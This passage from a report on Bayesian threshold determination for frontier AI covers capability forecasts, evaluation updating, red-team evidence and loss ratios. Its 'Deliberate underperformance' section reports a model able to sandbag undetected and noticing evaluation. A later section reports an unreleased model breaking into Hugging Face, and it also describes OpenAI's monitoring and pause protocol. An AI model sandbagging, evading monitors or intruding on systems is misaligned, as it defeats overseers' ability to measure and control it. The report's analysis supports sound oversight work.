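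A few thresholds concern the speed of progress instead of a level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's. Crossing it requires that capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation is a plausible cause. The prior for such a threshold has to be a distribution over the slope of the trend.

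### How far to trust a trend

Several curves may fit the same history but give different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's data with a Bayesian item response model, and all four fitted about equally well. One was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. A quadratic and a power law could bend upwards, and the fourth curve levelled off.

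| Curve | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

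The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends only slightly. But when the analyst added the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well.

The disagreement matters less for a determination than the table suggests. A developer needs to forecast one model that it has already trained, only a few months beyond the data. The curves are still close together at that range and diverge most for models that nobody will have to judge for years.

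The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models in the 2-to-30-minute range would seem to improve quickly without a matching gain in ability, so a line fitted across that range could give misleading forecasts for longer tasks.

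Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Part of this error cancels if the developer sets the threshold relative to earlier models on the same scale, but none of it cancels if the threshold is a fixed number of hours.

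### Faster progress and breaks in the trend

METR reported in 2025 that the time horizons of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated many of the models. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Estimated time horizons for single models changed more, falling by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for part of the apparent speed of progress.

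*METR Time Horizons* estimated from the recent figures that the doubling time was three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, and could not do so for much longer once it took a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

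Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting eight curves to early data and checking how well each predicted the performance of models released over the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a developer should be slow to assume the same speed-up for laboratory biology.

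Even a forecaster who allows for faster growth can underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The longest horizon measured by then was about 5 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

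The latest evidence points to another acceleration, at least at one company. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an internal version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). For capabilities in general, METR estimated an acceleration of about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

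The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends each broke only once, with the slope roughly doubling in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Both explanations support fitting the line to a developer's own models since its latest break. They differ on whether to expect the line to steepen again, and a prior should allow for both possibilities.

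In the worked example, suppose the trend rises by 12 points a year and the new model arrives six months after the previous one. If progress doubled at the start of those six months, the forecast would rise from 150 to 156 and the crossing probability from 15.9% to 34.5%. A developer that saw a 20% chance of this doubling would put the crossing probability at 0.8 × 15.9% + 0.2 × 34.5% = 19.6%. The rest of the example assumes the trend did not change and uses 15.9%.

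### Borrowing from the previous model

Developers have run many dangerous-capability tests on only one or two models, so these tests have no long trend. The previous model's results are then the best guide, but they describe a different model. Clinical trial statisticians have a similar problem when they reuse the control group of an earlier trial, and they give the old data less weight because the earlier patients may have differed from the new ones.

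One way to do this is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) × [likelihood of the earlier results at θ]^a

θ is the quantity to estimate, and p₀ is what the statistician believed about it before either study. The weight a ranges from 0, which ignores the old results, to 1, which counts them in full. Suppose the previous model solved 30 of 50 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. With a = 0.2, the developer treats this as 6 out of 10. If it considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of its estimate is 13.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 at a = 1.

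The discount widens the prior but leaves it centred close to the old model's result. New models are usually better, so the developer should also add the expected improvement. Otherwise the prior will be too low, and the developer will be more likely to miss a crossing. In the worked example, earlier tests put the previous model at 144 with a standard error of 4 points, and six months of progress is expected to add 6 points. With a = 0.16, the prior has a mean of 144 + 6 = 150 and a standard deviation of 4/√0.16 = 10, the same as the prior from the trend. The developer must not multiply the two priors together, because the previous model's score was already used to fit the trend and would be counted twice.

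A developer can estimate the discount from its own earlier models by measuring how far each model's score, plus the expected gain, was from the next model's score. If the typical miss was 10 points and the standard error was 4, then a = 4²/10² = 0.16.

A new training method weakens this evidence because the past misses came from models trained the old way. If the developer cuts a to 0.04, the standard deviation doubles to 20 and the crossing probability rises from 15.9% to 30.9%. A larger discount isn't always more cautious. If the forecast had been 170, above the threshold, the same change would have lowered the crossing probability from 84.1% to 69.1%. Epoch's two lines suggest that a major change in method can raise the starting level, so the developer should consider raising the forecast as well as widening it.

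The robust mixture prior makes the size of the discount depend on the new results. It combines an informative prior, based on earlier data, with a much vaguer one. In the example, the developer might give 80% weight to the original forecast and 20% to a distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 30 points. This raises the prior crossing probability to 20.1%. After the test, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the part that gave the result the higher probability. With a standard error of 5 points, a test result of 152 would cut the vague part's weight from 20% to about 9%, and a surprising result of 180 would raise it to 67%. After a change of training method, the developer can give the vague part a higher starting weight.

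### A prior from public test results

Evidence on how much such borrowing helps is scarce for AI models. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried a very simple version in a competition to predict how AI systems would do on unfamiliar benchmarks. For each system, they used public results to choose an average success rate m, or a general average if there were too few. They expressed this as a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion, and gave it the weight of two observations. After s successes in n attempts, the predicted success rate is

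(2m + s)/(2 + n)

If m is 0.6 and the system succeeds in two of its first three attempts, the prediction becomes 3.2/5 = 64%. After 31 attempts, the prior has only 6% of the weight.

The competition scored predictions made with between 0 and 31 results known by their average squared error. The method's error was 0.188, which is 24.6% lower than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. This improvement came from updating on results from the new benchmark, and the public results contributed little. In a separate comparison on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, the method had an error of 0.2003, while an otherwise identical method that started every system at 50% had an error of 0.1996. Before any results on the new benchmark were known, predictions from the public data were slightly worse than guessing 50%.

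These priors drew on a system's average across unrelated benchmarks and, for more than half of the pairs, on the general average of all systems. The previous model's results on the same test should be a better guide, but Ergun and colleagues did not test that. When they increased the prior's weight from two observations to 32, the error rose from 0.200 to 0.229.

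## Updating the prior on evaluation results

In the worked example, the developer forecasts a score of 150 for its new model and gives the model a 15.9% chance of being at or above the threshold of 160. After the developer runs its tests, how much the results should change that probability depends on how precise the tests are and how much they understate what the model can do.

### Combining the forecast with a score

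If the prior and the test error both follow normal distributions, the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies between the forecast and the score. Let the prior have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and let the test give a score x with standard error e. Then

w = s₀² / (s₀² + e²)

posterior mean = m₀ + w × (x − m₀)

posterior standard deviation = s₀ × √(1 − w)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise test and close to 0 for a noisy one.

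Suppose the model scores 155 with a standard error of 5. The weight is 100/125 = 0.8, so the posterior has a mean of 154 and a standard deviation of 4.47. The crossing probability is

Φ((154 − 160)/4.47) = Φ(−1.34) = 9.0%

The crossing probability fell from 15.9% to 9.0% even though the model did better than forecast, because the prior was wide enough to allow for scores well above 160 and the test result made most of those scores unlikely. With a standard error of 10, the same result would have lowered the probability only to 14.4%.

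Bayes' rule can also be written with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the model is above the threshold, divided by their probability if it is below. In the example, the prior odds are 0.159/0.841 = 0.189 and the posterior odds are 0.099, so the likelihood ratio for a score of 155 is 0.52. Each probability is an average over the capability levels on that side of the threshold, weighted by the prior, so developers with different priors can get different ratios from the same score.

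The rule is to declare when the posterior odds are at least 1/L. A developer can therefore avoid declaring only if the likelihood ratio is below 1/(L × prior odds). With L = 10, this limit is 0.53 in the example, and the score of 155 only just meets it.

### When there are few tasks

Dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed *HiBayES* for such cases (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of a benchmark on which 25% correct answers would be a cause for concern, and point out that few people would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. A posterior avoids this problem by giving the probability that a model's true success rate is above 25%. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, that probability is 46% for a model that solves 2 of 10 tasks and about 14% for one that solves 20 of 100.

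HiBayES fits hierarchical models, which estimate the success rate on each test partly from results on related tests. Suppose an AI model averages 50% across several biology tests, its true success rates on them typically differ from that average by 10 points, and it solves 7 of 10 tasks on one of them. The standard error of that 70% is 14.5 points, so the test's own result gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 14.5²) = 0.32, and the estimate for that test is 56%. This keeps a few lucky answers from being mistaken for a breakthrough, but it could also hide a real one if the AI model is unusually good at the one skill that matters. A developer should therefore be wary of pooling a test of the dangerous ability itself with tests of easier skills.

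Extra tasks help only if they are about as hard as the threshold requires. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) assembled 19,535 questions and rated the demands of each from 0 to 5. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2. In their Bayesian model, thin coverage of an ability widens the posterior, whereas an average score would hide the thin coverage.

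### What a clean result is worth

A test for a dangerous capability may also produce no successes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when a test with no successes is strong evidence against a capability.

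Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk", a model gives a harmful output to a share p of the test prompts. Under "acceptable risk", the share is r × p, and Kaur usually sets r at 0.5. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A clean result on every prompt would lower a 50% prior probability of elevated risk only to 44%.

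The ratio a developer needs is again 1/(L × prior odds). With L = 100 and even prior odds it is 0.01, which requires the following numbers of prompts without a single harmful output:

| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, because seeing no harm is less surprising when the harm is rare. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, enough for the first row but not the others. The loss ratio and the prior matter less because they enter through a logarithm. At a harm rate of 1%, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 915 prompts to 1,372, and replacing even odds with the worked example's prior reduces it to about 580.

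Kaur also finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the harm rate is above 0.13%, but this offers limited reassurance. At a harm rate of 1%, an elevated-risk model would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one is also evidence of acceptable risk. At 0.01%, one harmful output nearly doubles the odds of elevated risk, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

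### Telling capable models from incapable ones

Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers can learn much more from each attempt than a fixed list of prompts would show. Let q₁ be the probability that one testing campaign draws out the dangerous ability if the model is above the threshold, and q₀ the probability that it appears to do so if the model is below. After n failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

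| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio after one failed campaign | Failed campaigns needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 12 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | No number is enough |

The success rate against a capable model is 90% in every row, but how much evidence a failure provides depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. In the first row, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. In the last row, the testers get the same result from both kinds of model, so they learn nothing. A developer that reports only how often its testers succeed therefore omits half the information readers need to interpret a failure.

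A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counting them as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different tester or random seed.

To measure q₁, the developer needs a reference model known to have the ability. If its testers fail with the new model but have never succeeded with any other, the testers may be at fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. The most advanced developers may struggle to get a good reference, since their new model could be the first to cross the threshold. They could train an older model on the dangerous task, but an ability taught that directly may be easier to draw out. Measuring q₀ is harder still. If the developer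 can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit errs toward treating a failed campaign as weaker evidence.

### What these figures assume

Kaur's harm rates measure what a model does when prompted, so a model that refuses every dangerous request gets a low harm rate whether or not it could answer. To use the formula to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, the developer should apply it to a version of the model that rarely refuses and count successes at the dangerous task.

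The number of prompts required also depends on how different the two hypotheses are. If the rate under acceptable risk were 90% of the rate under elevated risk rather than half, the first row would require about 4,560 prompts instead of 915. Models just above and just below a threshold behave almost identically, so no realistic test can separate them. Kaur's figures are most useful for models that are clearly on one side of the threshold.

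The formula assumes independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the number needed rises from 915 to about 1,740. With families of 25, it rises to about 3,100.

Kaur had to assume the harm rates, since few developers have published theirs. For weapons-related harms, the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so a developer may not know whether it needs a thousand prompts or a hundred thousand. Clean results also don't carry over to prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. However, those queries came from ordinary use, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

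### How wide a likelihood can be

In the worked example, the test error is half the uncertainty in the forecast. Real tests can be much less precise. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and recalculating the horizon. The upper end is 11 times the lower, equivalent to about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. One of METR's researchers had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

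Adding difficult tasks narrowed the interval considerably. When METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, its estimate for the same model became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end was now about four times the lower.

These tasks are now too easy for newer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. AISI had the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of narrow cybersecurity tests. Results like these put a lower limit on capability but hardly any upper limit. If the developer in the worked example learned only that its model was above 155, because the test contained nothing harder, the crossing probability would rise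 from 15.9% to 51%, a figure determined by the shape of the prior above 155.

METR's interval also leaves out some systematic errors. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower them by another 30% or so, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A developer that uses time horizons should allow for these errors as well as for incomplete elicitation, which biases the estimates in the opposite direction.

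### Elicitation shortfall

The developer can treat a score x as the model's true capability, minus the elicitation shortfall, plus random error with standard deviation e. If the shortfall has a mean of d and a standard deviation of u, the likelihood is centred on x + d instead of x, and its standard error grows from e to √(e² + u²).

Researchers have started to measure how large the shortfall can be. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in 2025, cites research in which better prompts, tools and scaffolds improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much more text to work with, measured in tokens, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They then compared performance at the usual limit with performance at their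 own:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
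| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

No single correction would suit all five. The large gains were also very uneven, so the likelihood needs to be widened as well as shifted. FrontierMath's figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, so their results best describe a user who can recognise success. That fits a hacker, who can see whether an attack works, better than a novice following a laboratory procedure, who may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

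The largest measured shortfalls are in cybersecurity. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that difference equals about 13 months of progress. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the shortfall measured on one model may underestimate the shortfall on the next.

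Other parts of the set-up can matter less. When METR ran the same tasks on two software systems, o3's horizon was 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other. Because the effect varies, a developer has to say which methods it tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this information describes only a testing configuration.

In the worked example, suppose earlier experiments suggest a shortfall with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4. The likelihood is now centred on 158, with a standard error of √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. The posterior has a mean of 155.7 and a standard deviation of 5.4, and the crossing probability is 21.1%.

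| Allowance for the shortfall | Crossing probability |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Widening only | 11.6% |
| Shift only | 21.0% |
| Shift and widening | 21.1% |

The same score of 155 is now evidence for a crossing, because it raises the probability above the prior's 15.9%. Nearly all of the change comes from the shift. After the shift, widening the likelihood has two opposing effects, because it spreads out the posterior but also gives more weight to the lower forecast. At L = 10, the allowance changes the decision from not declaring to declaring, but the first result was so close to the cutoff that a shift of a tenth of a point would have done the same.

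A developer that wanted to avoid declaring could assume a small shortfall. Requiring the developer to set the allowance before seeing the score, using recorded gains from retesting earlier models with better methods, would make this harder to hide. The earlier models' scores also affect the prior, and the example assumes that the developer had already corrected them. If they were too low by the same 3 points, the forecast should be 153 and the crossing probability 26.1%.

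### Deliberate underperformance

A model that underperforms on purpose could understate its ability by much more than a few points. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The tests therefore show that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it would do so without being instructed to. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra also remarked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limited what its own tests could show.

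A developer can represent this risk as a small probability of a large shortfall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model in the example is underperforming on purpose, in which case the total shortfall has a mean of 20 points and a standard deviation of 10. With a score of 155, the crossing probability rises only from 21.1% to about 22%, because a model underperforming by that much would seldom score so high. With a score of 140, it rises from 0.3% to 2.0%, and nearly nine-tenths of that 2.0% comes from the possibility of deliberate underperformance. At L = 100, where the cutoff is 0.99%, this increase would change the decision.

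Low scores may be even weaker evidence than this, since more capable models are probably better at hiding their abilities. Using a reference model that cooperates with its testers doesn't solve the problem either, because testers would draw out its abilities more often than those of a model that resisted them. The rest of the worked example ignores deliberate underperformance and uses the crossing probability of 21.1%.

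## Setting the loss ratio

The crossing probability of 21.1% in the worked example justifies declaring the threshold crossed if a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only three times as bad. To set the ratio, the developer has to work out how bad each error would be.

### What a missed crossing costs

As in the loss table, the loss from a missed crossing is the harm that the withheld safeguards would have averted, minus the cost of those safeguards. If the safeguards are useless, the loss ratio is small no matter how severe the harm is.

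The low ratio applies only to the developer's weak safeguards, so it does not reward the developer for having them. The developer could also keep the model off the market, which would avert much more harm and cost the developer much more. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that a precaution must be specified before anyone can decide whether it is warranted, because each precaution has its own losses from error. OpenAI would therefore need one loss ratio for its High threshold, which delays release until safeguards are ready, and another for its Critical threshold, which also restricts development.

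The harm averted also depends on other companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that one developer's safeguards are less effective if its competitors lack comparable ones. If half the attackers the safeguards stop would switch to a rival's model and do the same damage, the safeguards avert only half as much harm.

### What a false alarm costs

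A false alarm can delay a release, use up computing power, cause legitimate users to be refused, and hold back any benefits the model would have provided. It can also damage the developer's credibility, because people may take its next declaration less seriously. A missed crossing that becomes public would damage credibility too, so the loss estimates for both errors should include it.

Both sides of the ratio should count losses to the same people. Kaivanto would count losses to all of society, including future generations. On that view, revenue that moves to a competitor during a delay is mostly not a loss, because customers still get a service. A developer that counted only its own losses would also leave out most of the harm from a missed crossing, so its loss ratio could be far too low.

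Safeguards can cause harm. A filter that blocks attackers may also stop security staff from finding and fixing flaws. Kaivanto cites the replacement of refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer with others that contribute to global warming. Such side effects occur whether or not the precaution was needed, so they reduce the net loss from a missed crossing and increase the loss from a false alarm.

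### An invented estimate

Suppose that a model above the threshold, without the stronger safeguards, would add 1% to the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion in harm. The safeguards would avert half of this, and a false alarm would cost $50 million. All these figures are invented. A missed crossing that lasts a year then costs

0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 = $500 million

and the loss ratio is 500/50 = 10. The added chance of an attack is probably the hardest figure to estimate, and the ratio rises in proportion to it:

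| Added yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm averted by safeguards | Loss ratio L | Declaration cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3% | $150 million | 3 | 25% |
| 1% | $500 million | 10 | 9.1% |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 100 | 0.99% |

The table leaves out the cost of the safeguards when the model does need them. If that is also $50 million, the cost of a missed crossing in the central case falls to $450 million, L falls to 9 and the cutoff rises to 10%. The correction matters far more in the top row, where the safeguards would cost $50 million and avert $50 million of harm, so a developer would gain nothing by declaring a crossing even if it were certain of one. The worked example keeps L = 10 for simplicity.

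The loss ratio L also depends on how long the error lasts. If the developer retests after three months and corrects its mistake, the missed crossing costs only $125 million. The cost of a delayed launch would not shrink in the same way, so L could fall to 2.5. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and the harm may continue for years. Kaivanto adds that with irreversible mistakes of this kind, society also loses the chance to decide later, with better tests.

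### What safeguards have cost

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than train it. OpenAI published this figure after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence had suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute.

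The 20% applies only to monitored work and varies a good deal between workloads. Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". A developer that spent $250 million a year on monitored inference would pay about $50 million for monitoring, the same as the invented cost of a false alarm.

Delay may cost a developer more than computing does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The declaration accounts for only part of these costs, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in.

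The break-in gives some idea of the opposite error. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what it could do. The new monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause could cut short a long intrusion but might come too late for a quick one, so a developer shouldn't assume that monitoring prevents all the harm.

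For misuse filters, the developer must also count the losses to people whose legitimate requests the filters refuse. Anthropic called the extra computing cost of its weapons filters for Claude Opus 4 moderate, but that cost doesn't include users' losses. In another invented case, if a filter wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of 2 billion legitimate requests a year, and each refusal wastes $5 of someone's time, the yearly cost is $10 million. Most of it may fall on a few groups, such as biologists, for whom the model could become nearly useless.

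### Estimating the harm

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the product without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success does $1 million in damage, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, the total becomes $225 million, so AI has added $125 million.

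For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, which they treat as a lower bound. A developer that used the reported losses as its baseline would start from a figure 30 times smaller.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the added harm from a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require the developer to limit attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm. If safeguards averted half of that and a false alarm cost $50 million, the loss ratio would be about 670.

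That ratio is only as reliable as its inputs, and Anterola and colleagues stress that they chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricted access for illustration. Their $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that applies it to single incidents, but they apply it to a yearly total. They found too little evidence to support any figure for biological weapons, so a developer setting L for a biological threshold would have to rely much more on judgement.

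A Bayesian network can show how uncertain such estimates are. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as a model's hacking skill, and arrows show which quantities depend on which. When evidence changes the probabilities at one node, software updates the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks partly because researchers have used them for rare accidents with few records, such as ship collisions. It also warns that there is no objective data on intolerable AI risks to validate a network against, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

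Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine networks for attacks ranging from simple phishing to state espionage. Each network links AI benchmark scores to the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Expected yearly losses rose in seven of the nine cases with the best AI of late 2025.

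Most of the estimates of AI's effect came from language models simulating experts. For ransomware attacks on small firms, human experts also gave estimates, and they expected much larger increases in risk than the models did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The average of the human estimates lay above the middle half of their distribution. A few very bad outcomes therefore accounted for much of the expected loss, so a developer that used a typical outcome instead of the average would set L too low.

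Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Their networks therefore estimate all the harm that AI adds, while a loss ratio requires the part that safeguards would avert.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified risk scores may end a debate too early. The same objection applies to a loss ratio, because it reduces its components to one number. This is a good reason to publish those components and a range for each.

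### Asking experts and decision-makers

Many of the inputs to a loss ratio have to come from people's judgement. Jackson and colleagues list several established methods for collecting these judgements, including Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues used another, the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again on their own.

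Collecting these estimates is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and fully covering one type of attack would have required 50 estimates from each. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. This suggests that a developer should ask about each component separately and check the experts' reasons, because such a mistake would be hard to spot in a single figure for L.

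The developer also has to combine the experts' answers correctly. Suppose three experts agree about the loss from a false alarm, but their estimates of the harm from a missed crossing imply loss ratios of 3, 10 and 100. If the developer considers them equally likely to be right, it should average the harm, which gives L = 38 and a cutoff of 2.6%. The geometric mean, a common choice for figures that differ by large factors, would understate the expected harm, giving L = 14 and a cutoff of 6.5%. If the experts disagree about how bad a given harm is, rather than how likely it is, averaging cannot resolve the disagreement.

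Decision-makers can also give a ratio directly by answering indifference questions, which find the point where someone considers two options equally good. An interviewer might ask how many false alarms a person would accept to avoid one missed crossing. An answer of 20 means L = 20. The interviewer could then describe models with different crossing probabilities and ask at what probability the person would start to declare. Someone who would declare at 10% but not at 5% has a loss ratio between 9 and 19. This conflicts slightly with the first answer, so the interviewer would ask them to reconsider. These answers don't show why someone chose a ratio, and are most useful as a check on an estimate built from its components.

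### When the evidence stops mattering

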